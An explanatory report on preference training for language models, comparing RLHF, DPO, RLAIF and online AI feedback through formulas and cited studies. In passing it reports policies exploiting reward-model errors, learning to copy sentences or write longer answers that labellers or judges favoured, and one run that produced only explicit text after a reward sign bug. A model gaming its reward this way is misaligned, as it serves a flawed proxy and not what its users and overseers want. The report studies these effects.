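# Online AI feedback versus online RLHF for aligning language models

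## How preference training works and where the labels enter

A large language model first learns to predict the next word across a large amount of text. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues pointed out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that this is a different task from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. A model with no other training often makes up facts, writes toxic text or ignores the instruction. In this literature, alignment means further training that brings a model's answers closer to what people want. Much of that training uses preferences. Somebody compares two answers to the same question and labels one as better, and an algorithm adjusts the model towards that answer. When people compare the answers, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Since 2022 researchers have also used an AI judge, a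 second language model that reads both answers and picks the better one. The effect of replacing people with an AI judge depends on where the labels enter the training and how old they are when the model learns from them.

### One prompt through the loop

*Direct Language Model Alignment from Online AI Feedback* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example prompt "What are recommended places to visit in Paris?" The model in training, called the policy, writes two answers. One recommends Notre-Dame, and the other advises the reader to avoid Paris and see the countryside. The answers differ because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) and picks one at random according to those probabilities. If the labeller prefers the Notre-Dame answer, an algorithm changes the policy's parameters to make that answer more probable and the other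 less probable. The process then repeats with the next prompt.

The probability of a whole answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{j} \pi_\theta(y_j \mid x, y_{<j})$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy and $\theta$ stands for its parameters. Every method below is a way of changing this quantity.

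Human labellers can rarely keep up with such a loop. Guo and colleagues needed about 2,000 training steps, or 256,000 samples, before a model's behaviour visibly changed. For InstructGPT, the model that made RLHF the standard recipe, Ouyang and colleagues had human rankings for about 33,000 prompts. The usual remedy is to train a model to stand in for the labellers.

### From demonstrations to a reward model

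Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes before any comparison of answers. People write good answers to a set of prompts, and the model learns to imitate them by minimising the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ over those answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors and used about 13,000 prompts for this stage. The SFT model is the policy's starting point, and a frozen copy of it usually serves as the reference model. Later training discourages the policy from drifting away from this reference.

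Next come the comparisons. The InstructGPT labellers ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, so that one ranking yielded between 6 and 36 pairs. On these pairs the team trained a reward model, a language model whose last layer gives a single number for a prompt and an answer. The link between such numbers and a labeller's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}} = \sigma(r_1 - r_2)$$

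The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the rewards of the two answers, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a gap of one point gives 73%, and a gap of three gives 95%. Training picks the reward model's parameters $\phi$ to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. In the notation of Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, $y_w$ is the answer the labeller preferred and $y_l$ is the one the labeller rejected. The reward gap between the two answers and the loss on that pair are

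$$\delta = r_\phi(x,y_w) - r_\phi(x,y_l), \qquad \text{loss} = -\log\sigma(\delta)$$

Training minimises the average of this loss over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of labelled pairs.

The formula depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding ten points to every answer's reward changes nothing, and a reward of 2.5 means nothing by itself. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) explains that the formula assumes a person perceives each answer's true reward plus independent random noise of a particular shape. The formula therefore treats disagreement between labellers as noise. If half of them firmly want one answer and half firmly want the other, the fitted difference in reward is zero, the same as if no one had a preference.

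A reward model also does not reproduce its labellers' choices exactly. Ouyang and colleagues split their labellers into five groups, trained reward models on four and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labellers they had trained on and 69.6% of those made by the held-out labellers.

### The reinforcement step and the KL penalty

With a reward model in hand, the policy can practise without people. It answers a prompt, the reward model scores the answer, and the algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The goal has two parts:

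$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim \mathcal{D},\, y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big]$$

Training maximizes the policy's average reward on its own answers, minus a penalty for departing from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The penalty is a constant $\beta$ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's answers. The divergence is zero when the two models agree and grows as the policy concentrates on answers that the reference model would rarely give. According to Rafailov and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate and prevents the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

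The experiments repeatedly use two algorithms for this step, proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO). PPO adjusts the policy token by token, keeps each update small, and uses an extra network to estimate the expected reward. RLOO samples several answers to the same prompt and reinforces each according to how far its reward exceeds the average reward of the others, so it doesn't need the extra network.

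### Direct preference optimisation

Rafailov and colleagues showed that the reward model and the reinforcement step can both go. Their method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), begins from a known solution. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximises the objective above is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

In words: take the reference model's probabilities and tilt them towards high reward. The term $Z(x)$, which makes the probabilities add up to one, is a sum over every possible answer, and nobody can compute it in practice. But taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

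$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$$

and Bradley-Terry needs only the difference between the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. $Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. Putting the policy itself where the reward stood in the reward model's loss yields the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,\big[h_\theta(x,y_w) - h_\theta(x,y_l)\big]\Big)\Big], \qquad h_\theta(x,y) = \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x) - \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

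Here $h_\theta(x,y)$ measures, on a logarithmic scale, how much more probable the policy makes an answer than the reference model does. The other symbols are as before. The prompt is $x$, the preferred answer is $y_w$, and the rejected answer is $y_l$. The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over $\mathcal{D}$, the set of labelled pairs. The policy $\pi_\theta$ has parameters $\theta$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the frozen reference model. The logistic function is $\sigma$, and the positive constant $\beta$ controls how close the policy stays to the reference model.

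At the start the policy equals the reference model, so $h_\theta$ is zero for both answers and the formula gives every pair even odds. Each update then pushes the probability of $y_w$ up and that of $y_l$ down, with most weight on the pairs that the policy still orders wrongly. But the loss depends only on the difference in $h_\theta$ between the two answers, so it can fall while both become less probable. In *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024), Tang, Guo and colleagues found that the preferred answers in the original dataset lost probability during training in all their runs, which used a close relative of DPO. A fixed set of pairs does not control which other answers gain that probability.

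### Fresh answers and old labels

Guo and colleagues define two distinctions in an appendix. Learning is online if the current policy writes the answers during training and a preference function (a person, a reward model or an AI judge) judges them immediately. It is offline if the answers and their labels are fixed before training. The second distinction depends only on which model wrote the answers. Learning is on-policy if the current policy wrote them, and off-policy if any other model did, including an earlier version of the same policy. Ordinary DPO is therefore both offline and off-policy, even when the SFT model wrote every answer in the dataset, because the policy differs from the SFT model after the first update.

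A run can be online and partly off-policy if it mixes fresh pairs with stored ones, though Guo and colleagues called this rare. Usage also varies slightly. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (Winata, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) divides only the online methods into on-policy and off-policy.

By these definitions, standard RLHF is online in its reinforcement step. The policy writes new answers and the reward model scores them immediately; Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, describe the reward model as supplying "online feedback". But no person sees those answers. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for PPO had no human labels. Most of their human comparisons were of answers from earlier, supervised models and so predated the policy being trained, though some were of answers from PPO policies. They noted that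 one can also collect new comparisons on the latest policy and retrain the reward model.

Tang and colleagues found that a trained preference model, the counterpart of a reward model in their set-up, became less accurate as the policy moved away from the preference model's training data. They measured accuracy on pairs of responses that the policy produced during training, counting how often the preference model agreed with a larger model that stood in for human raters. The experiment therefore shows the decline under controlled conditions, but not how large it would be with real people.

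The same experiments give the best reason to care whether answers are fresh. The online and offline runs started from the same labelled pairs and used the same loss, but the offline policy trained directly on those pairs, while the online policy trained on its own new answers, labelled by a preference model that had learned from the pairs. Although the online runs had no extra information from the simulated raters, they reached higher peak win rates on all four tasks and generally did better at equal KL divergence from the SFT model. Tang and colleagues then saved every pair from an online run, shuffled the order and trained a new policy on them. This barely helped on three of the four tasks, so a wider variety of answers alone can't explain the online advantage. Light shuffling didn't hurt performance, which suggests that slightly stale answers do little harm. The policies had only 770 million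 parameters, and Tang and colleagues cautioned that state-of-the-art models might behave differently.

### Four separate choices

Preference training involves four design choices, and published comparisons often change several of them at once. The labels can come from people or an AI judge, and they can be collected before or during training. The policy can learn from the labels directly or through a reward model trained on them. A label can be a choice between two answers or a score for one.

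Besides RLHF and offline DPO, this report covers three methods that use an AI judge. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) keeps the RLHF pipeline but trains the reward model on the judge's choices. Online AI feedback (OAIF), from Guo and colleagues, has the judge label pairs of responses from the current policy and immediately trains the policy on those labels with a DPO-type loss. *Direct Advantage Regression* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents DAR, which trains the policy on the judge's scores through weighted supervised learning.

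| Method | Who labels | When | Reward model in between? | Form of the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | People | Mostly before the reinforcement step | Yes | Choice |
| RLAIF | AI judge | Before the reinforcement step | Yes | Choice |
| Offline DPO | People, in the original version | Before training | No | Choice |
| OAIF | AI judge | During training | No | Choice |
| DAR | AI judge | During training | No | Score |

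The table shows each method in its usual form, but other combinations exist. In iterative DPO, a reward model labels fresh pairs for the DPO loss, and He and colleagues also ran DAR with a reward model that others had trained on human preferences.

Only the labeller changes between RLHF and RLAIF, so a careful comparison of the two can help isolate the effect of AI labels. OAIF differs from RLHF in three ways. It uses an AI judge, its labels are fresh, and it has no reward model to go out of date. If OAIF performs better, any of these differences may be the reason. The training algorithm usually changes as well, which can affect results considerably on its own. Ahmadian and colleagues reported that a plain policy-gradient method beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, depending on the dataset and base model.

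### Win rate and human-AI agreement

Most of the evidence is reported as one of two percentages. The first is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a human or AI evaluator prefers one model's answer to another's. It depends on what the model is compared with. Labellers preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 85% of the time, but 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few worked examples.

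Preferences also depend on the evaluator's instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their labellers to prioritise helpfulness when labelling training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluation. The labellers had not written the prompts, so they had to guess what the writers wanted. The team therefore described its model as aligned to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly its labellers and researchers, and did not claim that it was aligned to human values in general. Despite the 85% preference rate, the model showed no significant improvement over GPT-3 on two standard tests of social bias.

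Length is another complication, because people and AI judges alike often favour longer answers, and Guo and colleagues found that their method produced them. The same run can also look good or bad depending on which saved version one tests. In the runs of Tang and colleagues, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the SFT model. Both Guo and colleagues and He and colleagues compared the best versions from their runs, which is a reasonably fair way to compare methods but shows little about the effects of training for too long.

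Human-AI agreement is the share of answer pairs on which the AI judge's label matches the human one. Guessing gives 50%, and 100% is not a sensible target because people disagree with each other. The InstructGPT labellers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who had produced no training data did so 77.3% of the time. Guo and colleagues used Google's PaLM 2-L as their AI judge and measured its agreement with human labels at 73.2% on summaries, 69.1% on helpfulness and 69.8% on harmlessness. These figures are close to the human ones, but the comparison is loose because the prompts and answers were different.

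Even a judge that agreed with people as often as they agree with each other could produce poor training labels. Agreement is averaged over a fixed set of answer pairs, typically written by older models, and the policy will soon produce answers unlike them. The average also doesn't show whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose two judges each agree with people on 70 of every 100 pairs. One makes its 30 mistakes at random, and these largely cancel out over many thousands of labels. The other is wrong whenever the worse answer is longer, so a policy trained on its labels will learn to write long answers.

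## Online RLHF with human labellers

InstructGPT's labellers mostly compared answers from models older than the policy. Labellers can also judge the current policy's answers, and teams at OpenAI in 2019 and Anthropic in 2022 trained models this way. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) says the main difficulties with preference data are that it is expensive and complicated to collect and that it should describe answers from the model in training. Each difficulty makes the other worse because every update to the model makes the existing labels more outdated.

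### Labels throughout the run

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, on four tasks. Two were to continue a passage of fiction in a cheerful or vividly descriptive style, and two were to summarise news articles or Reddit posts. Labellers from Scale AI picked the best of four answers. The team trained a reward model on these choices and used PPO to train the policy against it.

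In the online version, people kept labelling while PPO ran. Before the policy wrote its $n$-th practice answer, the team required this many labels:

$$l(n) = N_r^0 + (N_r - N_r^0)\left(1 - \left(1 - \frac{n}{N_\pi}\right)^2\right)$$

Here $N_r^0$ is the number of labels collected before the policy starts training, $N_r$ is the final number of labels, and $N_\pi$ is the total number of practice answers, two million. The square shifts labelling towards the start of the run, so by halfway the labellers have supplied three quarters of the labels that were outstanding at the start. If they fell behind schedule, training paused. The team trained the reward model once before the run and 19 more times during it.

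The offline version used only labels on answers from the original language model. With 60,000 labels in each version, evaluators preferred the online model's summary for 64% of Reddit posts and 65% of news articles (the paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit). On the two style tasks, with 5,000 labels each, the versions performed about equally. Few comparisons vary the freshness of human labels and little else, but the summary result is uncertain. Repeating runs with human labellers was expensive, and single runs varied a lot. On Reddit posts, the online model with 60,000 labels beat the one with 30,000 only 40% of the time, which Ziegler and colleagues attributed to noise. Noise of that size could account for much of the online advantage.

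Running the system was also hard. Data collection, reward modelling and policy training depended on each other, so a bug in one stopped everything. Scale mixed questions with known answers into the real ones and dropped freelancers who did badly on them. But by the time this check exposed a poor worker, the reward model might already have learned from their labels. The check questions also used text from the original model, so they became less like the real questions as the policy changed. An earlier version of the project had asked for ratings from 1 to 10, which drifted as labellers got used to the policy's new answers.

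Fresh labels did not prevent the policy from learning to copy whole sentences, which it did 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news articles. The instructions told labellers to penalise inaccurate summaries but did not mention copying, and spotting copied sentences is a quick way to confirm that a summary is accurate. Labellers preferred the policy's summaries to ones written by people for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The team partly blamed the online set-up, which had made quality control too difficult for them to catch the problem.

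In another run, a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. The labellers had instructions to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the policy learned to write only sexually explicit text while the researchers slept. Ziegler and colleagues suggested that labellers should be able to stop a run. They also decided to collect future labels in batches, freezing the reward model and training the policy after each batch, then labelling answers from the new policy.

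### Weekly rounds

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) used rounds of this kind. Crowdworkers chatted with 52-billion-parameter language models. At each turn, they saw two replies and chose the more helpful and honest one. In a separate task, they tried to provoke harmful replies and chose the more harmful of the two. Unlike the InstructGPT labellers, these workers judged answers to their own questions.

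An experiment on reward models showed why fresh labels might help. Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against one of the two models. Both models scored the policy's answers about equally until roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave higher scores than the other, which suggests that the policy had begun to exploit that model's errors. They thought the reward models had seen too few good answers to judge the best ones reliably.

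To fix this, they trained the best policy they could, had crowdworkers compare its answers, added the new comparisons to all the old ones, and trained a new reward model and policy on the result. They repeated this about once a week for five weeks. RLHF tends to make a policy's answers less varied, so they showed the workers answers from several versions of the policy at once. The human judgements used to train the reward model were about one round behind the policy.

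| Stage | Source of the answers | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | The initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The initial model, with a reward model picking the best of several answers (usually 16) | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Online | Successive RLHF policies | 22,000 | None |

The online rounds therefore supplied less than a fifth of the helpfulness data and no harmlessness data. For reinforcement learning, the main experiments combined 137,000 prompts from the human conversations with 369,000 generated by a language model.

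Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online models to models trained only on the first two stages. But the online models also had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Bai and colleagues ran a controlled comparison. They trained one policy with a reward model that learned from the 44,000 base comparisons, and a second with a reward model that learned from an equally large mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each stage. With everything else the same, crowdworkers again clearly preferred the second policy. They reported the gap as curves of Elo scores, where a lead of 100 points corresponds to winning 64% of comparisons.

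That experiment rules out the amount of data and the training settings as explanations. It doesn't isolate the effect of labelling the current policy's answers, because another third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which also produces better answers than the base model. Bai and colleagues also noted that the quality of their crowdworkers had probably improved over the project, which would have made the later data better.

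Even with fresh labels, the final reward model predicted much larger improvements than crowdworkers reported. Part of the discrepancy arose because the policy added one reply to a conversation that other models had conducted during training, whereas crowdworkers held whole conversations with the models under test. Human choices also became harder to predict as the policy improved, because both answers in a pair were more often good. The reward model predicted 74% of these choices on held-out base data, 70% on rejection-sampling data and 67% on online data.

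### How often people agree

Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic researchers and crowdworkers chose the same reply only about 63% of the time, on roughly 320 examples. They called this poor compared with similar projects. They had selected workers for writing quality and had not filtered them by agreement.

Ziegler and colleagues had five labellers answer 5% of the questions. Their agreement percentages look lower because the labellers chose among four answers, where guessing gives 25% agreement. To compare studies, one can compute $(a-c)/(1-c)$, where $a$ is the observed agreement and $c$ is the agreement expected from guessing. This gives 0% for guessing and 100% for perfect agreement.

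| People compared | Task | Agreement | Guessing | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labellers, Ziegler and colleagues | Cheerful continuations | 38% | 25% | 17% |
| Labellers, Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 46% | 25% | 28% |
| Researchers, Ziegler and colleagues | Reddit summaries | 61% | 25% | 48% |
| Researchers and crowdworkers, Bai and colleagues | Assistant replies | 63% | 50% | 26% |
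| Training labellers, Ouyang and colleagues | Assistant replies | 72.6% | 50% | 45% |

The tasks differ, so small gaps in the last column mean little. The large gap between researchers and hired labellers on the same Reddit task suggests that agreement depends heavily on a shared understanding of the task. An AI judge's agreement rate will therefore vary greatly with whose labels it is compared with.

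A judge can also agree with people more often than they agree with each other. Suppose every pair has a right answer and each person finds it 75% of the time, with independent mistakes. Two people then agree $0.75^2 + 0.25^2 = 62.5\%$ of the time, but a judge that is always right agrees with each of them 75% of the time. A similar effect may explain why the largest reward model in the Anthropic study, which had learned from crowdworkers, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

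These calculations assume that people made the human labels. In 2026 the news site 404 Media reported that contractors had been removed from work rating ChatGPT's answers because they used AI to do it. According to International Business Times Australia's summary of the report, *OpenAI Contractors Fired for Using AI on ChatGPT Training Work*, 404 Media reviewed internal documents and interviewed three contractors, two of whom described such removals. Some of the projects can involve more than 10,000 people. The rules forbid AI tools, including the writing aid Grammarly. Because AI detectors are unreliable, reviewers are told to look for signs such as repetitive phrasing and unusually fast work. Mercor, a firm that supplies some of the contractors, said its contracts prohibit using language models and it removes anyone it catches.

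A fourth contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, admitted to choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. The sources were anonymous, and nobody has measured how common this is or how often labellers copy a chatbot's choice. Copying would inflate human-AI agreement, since an AI judge may match the "human" label simply because the two models tend to make similar choices. Random or deliberately bad labels would lower agreement even for a good judge. The reports concern recent commercial work. Bai and colleagues published their study before ChatGPT's release, so its labels are much less likely to have been copied from a chatbot.

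### What 256,000 labels would cost

Guo and colleagues needed 256,000 samples, from 2,000 training steps of 128 pairs each, to produce a visible change in behaviour. People would need more than a year to label them at the pace of Anthropic's online rounds, about 4,400 comparisons a week. At one minute per comparison, labelling would take about 4,270 hours. International Business Times Australia mentioned pay above $50 an hour for some ChatGPT rating assignments. At $50 an hour, the labels would cost about $213,000, or $640,000 if each comparison took three minutes. Neither figure includes test questions, repeated labels or discarded work, which Ziegler and colleagues said could exceed the real labelling in a short run.

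An AI judge would also need two queries per label, or 512,000 in total, because Guo and colleagues showed it each pair in both orders to counter position bias. If each query used 1,000 tokens, the total would be 512 million tokens, which would cost $512 at $1 per million tokens. The judge would cost as much as the one-minute human labels only at about $417 per million tokens.

Human labelling slows training as well as costing money. Each training step needs 128 new labels before the next can begin. Even if 128 people were always ready and each took exactly one minute per label, labelling alone would add 33 hours to the run.

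The cost gap between human and AI feedback is smaller when human labels train a reward model, which then scores the policy's answers. Ziegler and colleagues trained a policy on two million answers using at most 60,000 human labels, or more than 30 answers per label. On the same assumptions of one minute per comparison and $50 an hour, the 22,000 fresh comparisons in the Anthropic study would cost about $18,000. Periodic rounds of human labelling can therefore be affordable, even though having people label every batch is too expensive.

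Guo and colleagues noted that a chatbot's users could in principle replace their AI judge, which would align the model with a group or a single person. 256,000 samples is far too many for one person to label, though a large service could spread the work across its users. They mentioned low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added parameters, as a common way to learn from fewer samples, but thought that aligning a model with one person still needed fundamental advances. Companies can also pay people other than the users to judge real conversations. In September 2026, 404 Media described a project in which contractors score ChatGPT's replies to actual users, with flattery as one of the criteria.

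### A fixed reward model in place of people

Researchers who can't afford repeated human labelling often have a separate reward model label the new answers. *RLHF Workflow* (Dong, Xiong et al., 2024) gives a complete recipe for this approach. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty et al., 2024) uses a less common method that derives new preferences from the policy's own probabilities, so it needs only an initial set of labelled pairs.

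They first trained a reward model on a broad collection of public preference datasets. Their policy, based on LLaMA-3-8B, then generated several answers to each of 20,000 prompts. The reward model ranked the answers to each prompt, and the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked became the preferred and rejected answers for DPO. Training on these pairs produced a new policy, which answered the next 20,000 prompts. They ran three such rounds and kept the SFT model as the reference model throughout.

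As in the reinforcement step of standard RLHF, the answers and scores are new, but any human judgements behind the scores were made earlier. The reward model is never updated to fix its mistakes on the policy's later answers, whereas in the Anthropic rounds new human choices could correct it.

Relying on a dataset of answers from the initial model is a serious limitation because training can move the policy far from that model. Dong and colleagues, citing training curves from Bai and colleagues, noted that the average ratio of the trained policy's probability for an answer to the initial model's exceeded $e^{25}$, or about 70 billion. The dataset is unlikely to cover what such a policy writes.

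Working in rounds also has a theoretical argument behind it. Dong and colleagues summarised a theorem from a 2023 paper on iterative preference learning by Xiong and colleagues. The theorem applies when the reward can be written as a weighted sum of $d$ features of an answer, and each round compares the current best policy with a second policy chosen to explore uncertain answers. Ignoring logarithmic factors, about $d$ rounds of $d/\varepsilon^2$ comparisons are then enough, with high probability, to find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible value of the KL-penalised objective. Greater precision requires more labels in each round but not more rounds. But the theorem assumes the labels come from the true preferences. If a fixed reward model supplies them, the guarantee applies to that model's preferences, including its errors.

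The method worked well on automatic tests. On AlpacaEval 2, which reports length-corrected win rates, the SFT model scored 10.2%, ordinary offline DPO 22.5% and the three-round version 31.3%. The same final policy scored 37.2% when the evaluator, a GPT model, was configured differently. Dong and colleagues conjectured that such methods help because a reward model generalises better to new answers than a policy does. This is consistent with the experiments of Tang and colleagues, in which fresh answers helped even though the simulated raters provided no new information.

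The result also depended on the choice of reward model. When Dong and colleagues replaced theirs with an existing one, UltraRM-13B, the score fell to 20.7%, below offline DPO. UltraRM-13B favoured long answers more strongly, with an average correlation between length and reward of 0.19, compared with 0.06 for the original, and the policy trained with it wrote longer answers. Subtracting a length penalty from the original reward model's scores raised the AlpacaEval 2 result to 38.1% but lowered the score on another benchmark, Arena-Hard, from 29.1 to 22.1.

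## Google's comparison of human and AI preference labels

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced some of the human labels in Anthropic's RLHF pipeline with labels from a language model. People still chose the more helpful of two answers, but a language model chose the less harmful one. For each pair, the model received one of 16 written principles at random. One principle told it to choose what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would say. The team trained a single reward model on 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness and 182,831 AI comparisons of harmlessness, and left the reinforcement learning step unchanged.

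Crowdworkers judged the resulting assistant more harmless than one trained with human harmlessness labels, but the two differed in more than the source of those labels. Before reinforcement learning, the new assistant had already learned from answers that a model had criticised and rewritten to remove harm, whereas the RLHF assistant went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. Crowdworkers in the final test were also instructed to prefer answers that explained an objection over evasive ones, while the older human labels had probably rewarded evasion.

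Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024), in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, came much closer to changing only the labeller. The Google team had a language model relabel answer pairs that people had already labelled, then trained a separate reward model and policy on each set of labels. The study first appeared in 2023 and its models are long out of date, so its win rates are only of historical interest, but its design is still the clearest early test of replacing human labels with AI labels.

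### Two sets of labels for the same answers

Lee and colleagues ran experiments on three tasks. For summaries of Reddit posts, they used 92,000 comparisons collected by OpenAI. For helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue, they used two Anthropic datasets with more than 40,000 training examples each. The judge was PaLM 2 L, the large version of Google's 2023 model family, while the policy and the reward models came from the much smaller PaLM 2 XS. They trained the policy with a form of REINFORCE, a plain policy-gradient method, with a KL penalty and a value network like the one in PPO.

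To label two summaries, the team gave the judge a definition of a good summary, the Reddit post and both candidates, and asked it to explain which was better. They added this explanation to the prompt, ended the prompt with "Preferred Summary=" and measured the probability that the judge's next token would be 1 or 2. To counter position bias, they repeated the procedure with the summaries in the opposite order and averaged the results:

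$$p = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{P_{AB}(1)}{P_{AB}(1)+P_{AB}(2)} + \frac{P_{BA}(2)}{P_{BA}(1)+P_{BA}(2)}\right)$$

Here $p$ is the label for summary A, and $P_{AB}(1)$ is the judge's probability of writing 1 when A comes first. The other terms follow the same pattern. If A gets 70% when it comes first and 50% when it comes second, its label is 0.6. The reward model learns from a version of the Bradley-Terry loss that accepts such fractions:

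$$-p\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)-(1-p)\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

This loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=p$, so the optimal reward gap for a label of 0.6 is about 0.41. A plain human choice is labeled 1 or 0, so the loss keeps falling as the gap widens in favor of the chosen response.

The AI labels therefore differed from the human ones in form too. This may matter, because Bai and colleagues got much better results in their Constitutional AI experiments with probabilities than with ones and zeros. They also found that asking the model to reason before answering pushed its probabilities close to 0 or 1. Lee and colleagues asked their judge to reason before labeling summaries and helpfulness, but not harmlessness, so the harmlessness labels probably carried the most information about the judge's confidence.

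The AI pipeline also used human labels in a small way, to choose the AI judge's prompt. The team tried up to 11 prompts on each task, using 3,000 to 4,000 labelled pairs, and kept the prompt whose labels agreed most often with people's. The best prompts reached 78.0% agreement on summaries, 69.1% on helpfulness and 72.1% on harmlessness, one to three points above the simplest prompt. Adding worked examples helped only on harmlessness. Lee and colleagues compared the 78% with an estimate that people agree with each other on 73% to 77% of pairs in the OpenAI dataset. But they measured the judge only on pairs where the human labeller was highly confident. Those pairs are presumably easier, so the comparison favours the judge.

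### What the human evaluators preferred

Human raters judged the final policies. Lee and colleagues collected about 2,000 rating instances across all their experiments, each with one input and several answers. Three raters assessed each instance, giving about 18,000 ratings in total. They ranked the answers without ties for summarization and helpfulness, and marked each answer as harmless or harmful for the harmlessness task. Their agreement was reasonable, with a Kendall's W of 0.6 to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1.

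| Task | Measure | Result | Corrected for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | RLAIF preferred to SFT | 71% | 59% |
| Summaries | RLHF preferred to SFT | 73% | 61% |
| Summaries | RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 47% |
| Helpfulness | RLAIF preferred to SFT | 63% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | RLHF preferred to SFT | 64% | 61% |
| Helpfulness | RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 52% | 50% |
| Harmlessness | Harmless answers, SFT | 64% | 64% |
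| Harmlessness | Harmless answers, RLHF | 76% | 78% |
| Harmlessness | Harmless answers, RLAIF | 88% | 91% |

The last column matters because both kinds of preference training made summaries longer, from an average of 132 characters to more than 160. The team fitted a logistic regression that predicted the raters' choices from the ratio of the answers' lengths, then used it to estimate the win rates for answers of equal length. On summaries, this lowered both methods' win rates over SFT by 12 points. It barely changed the comparison between RLAIF and RLHF, whose summaries were about equally long.

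The differences between RLAIF and RLHF on summaries and helpfulness were not statistically significant, but the two methods could still differ by a few points. A comparison based on 500 inputs, for example, has a 95% margin of error of about four points either way. Results also varied between experiments. A policy trained on labels from the default summarisation prompt beat SFT 71% of the time in the main experiment and 67% in another.

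The share of harmless answers was 12 percentage points higher with AI labels than with human labels, a statistically significant difference. The experiment doesn't show why. The AI judge's probabilities may have helped, and the human labels may have been noisy, since even the reward model trained on them predicted only 72.1% of held-out human choices. A policy that refused every request would score 100% on this measure, so some of the gain could have come from less useful answers.

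The reward model trained on human labels predicted held-out human choices more accurately than the one trained on AI labels in every task, including summaries (79.3% to 74.2%) and helpfulness (76.0% to 67.8%). Yet the evaluators liked the resulting policies equally. This may be partly because a reward model can learn the habits of a particular group of labellers, which raises its accuracy on their other choices without making answers better for anyone else.

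A smaller experiment suggests that a more accurate reward model can accompany a worse policy. Lee and colleagues trained two summarisation policies on labels from different prompts. Labels from the more detailed prompt, which asked for reasoning, matched human preferences on 78.0% of pairs, compared with 76.1% for the simple prompt. However, the reward model trained on the simple prompt's labels was more accurate, at 77.9% against 74.2%. Evaluators preferred the policy trained on the detailed prompt's labels 59% of the time, or 55% after length correction. Because they had only two policies, Lee and colleagues drew no general conclusion about how agreement affects the final model.

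Google's researchers also read summaries from both policies to look for differences that might not show up in the win rates. The RLHF policy sometimes invented details, such as an age that the post never gave, while the RLAIF policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. In a blind comparison of 70 examples, though, raters' scores for accuracy, coverage and coherence didn't differ significantly between the two policies.

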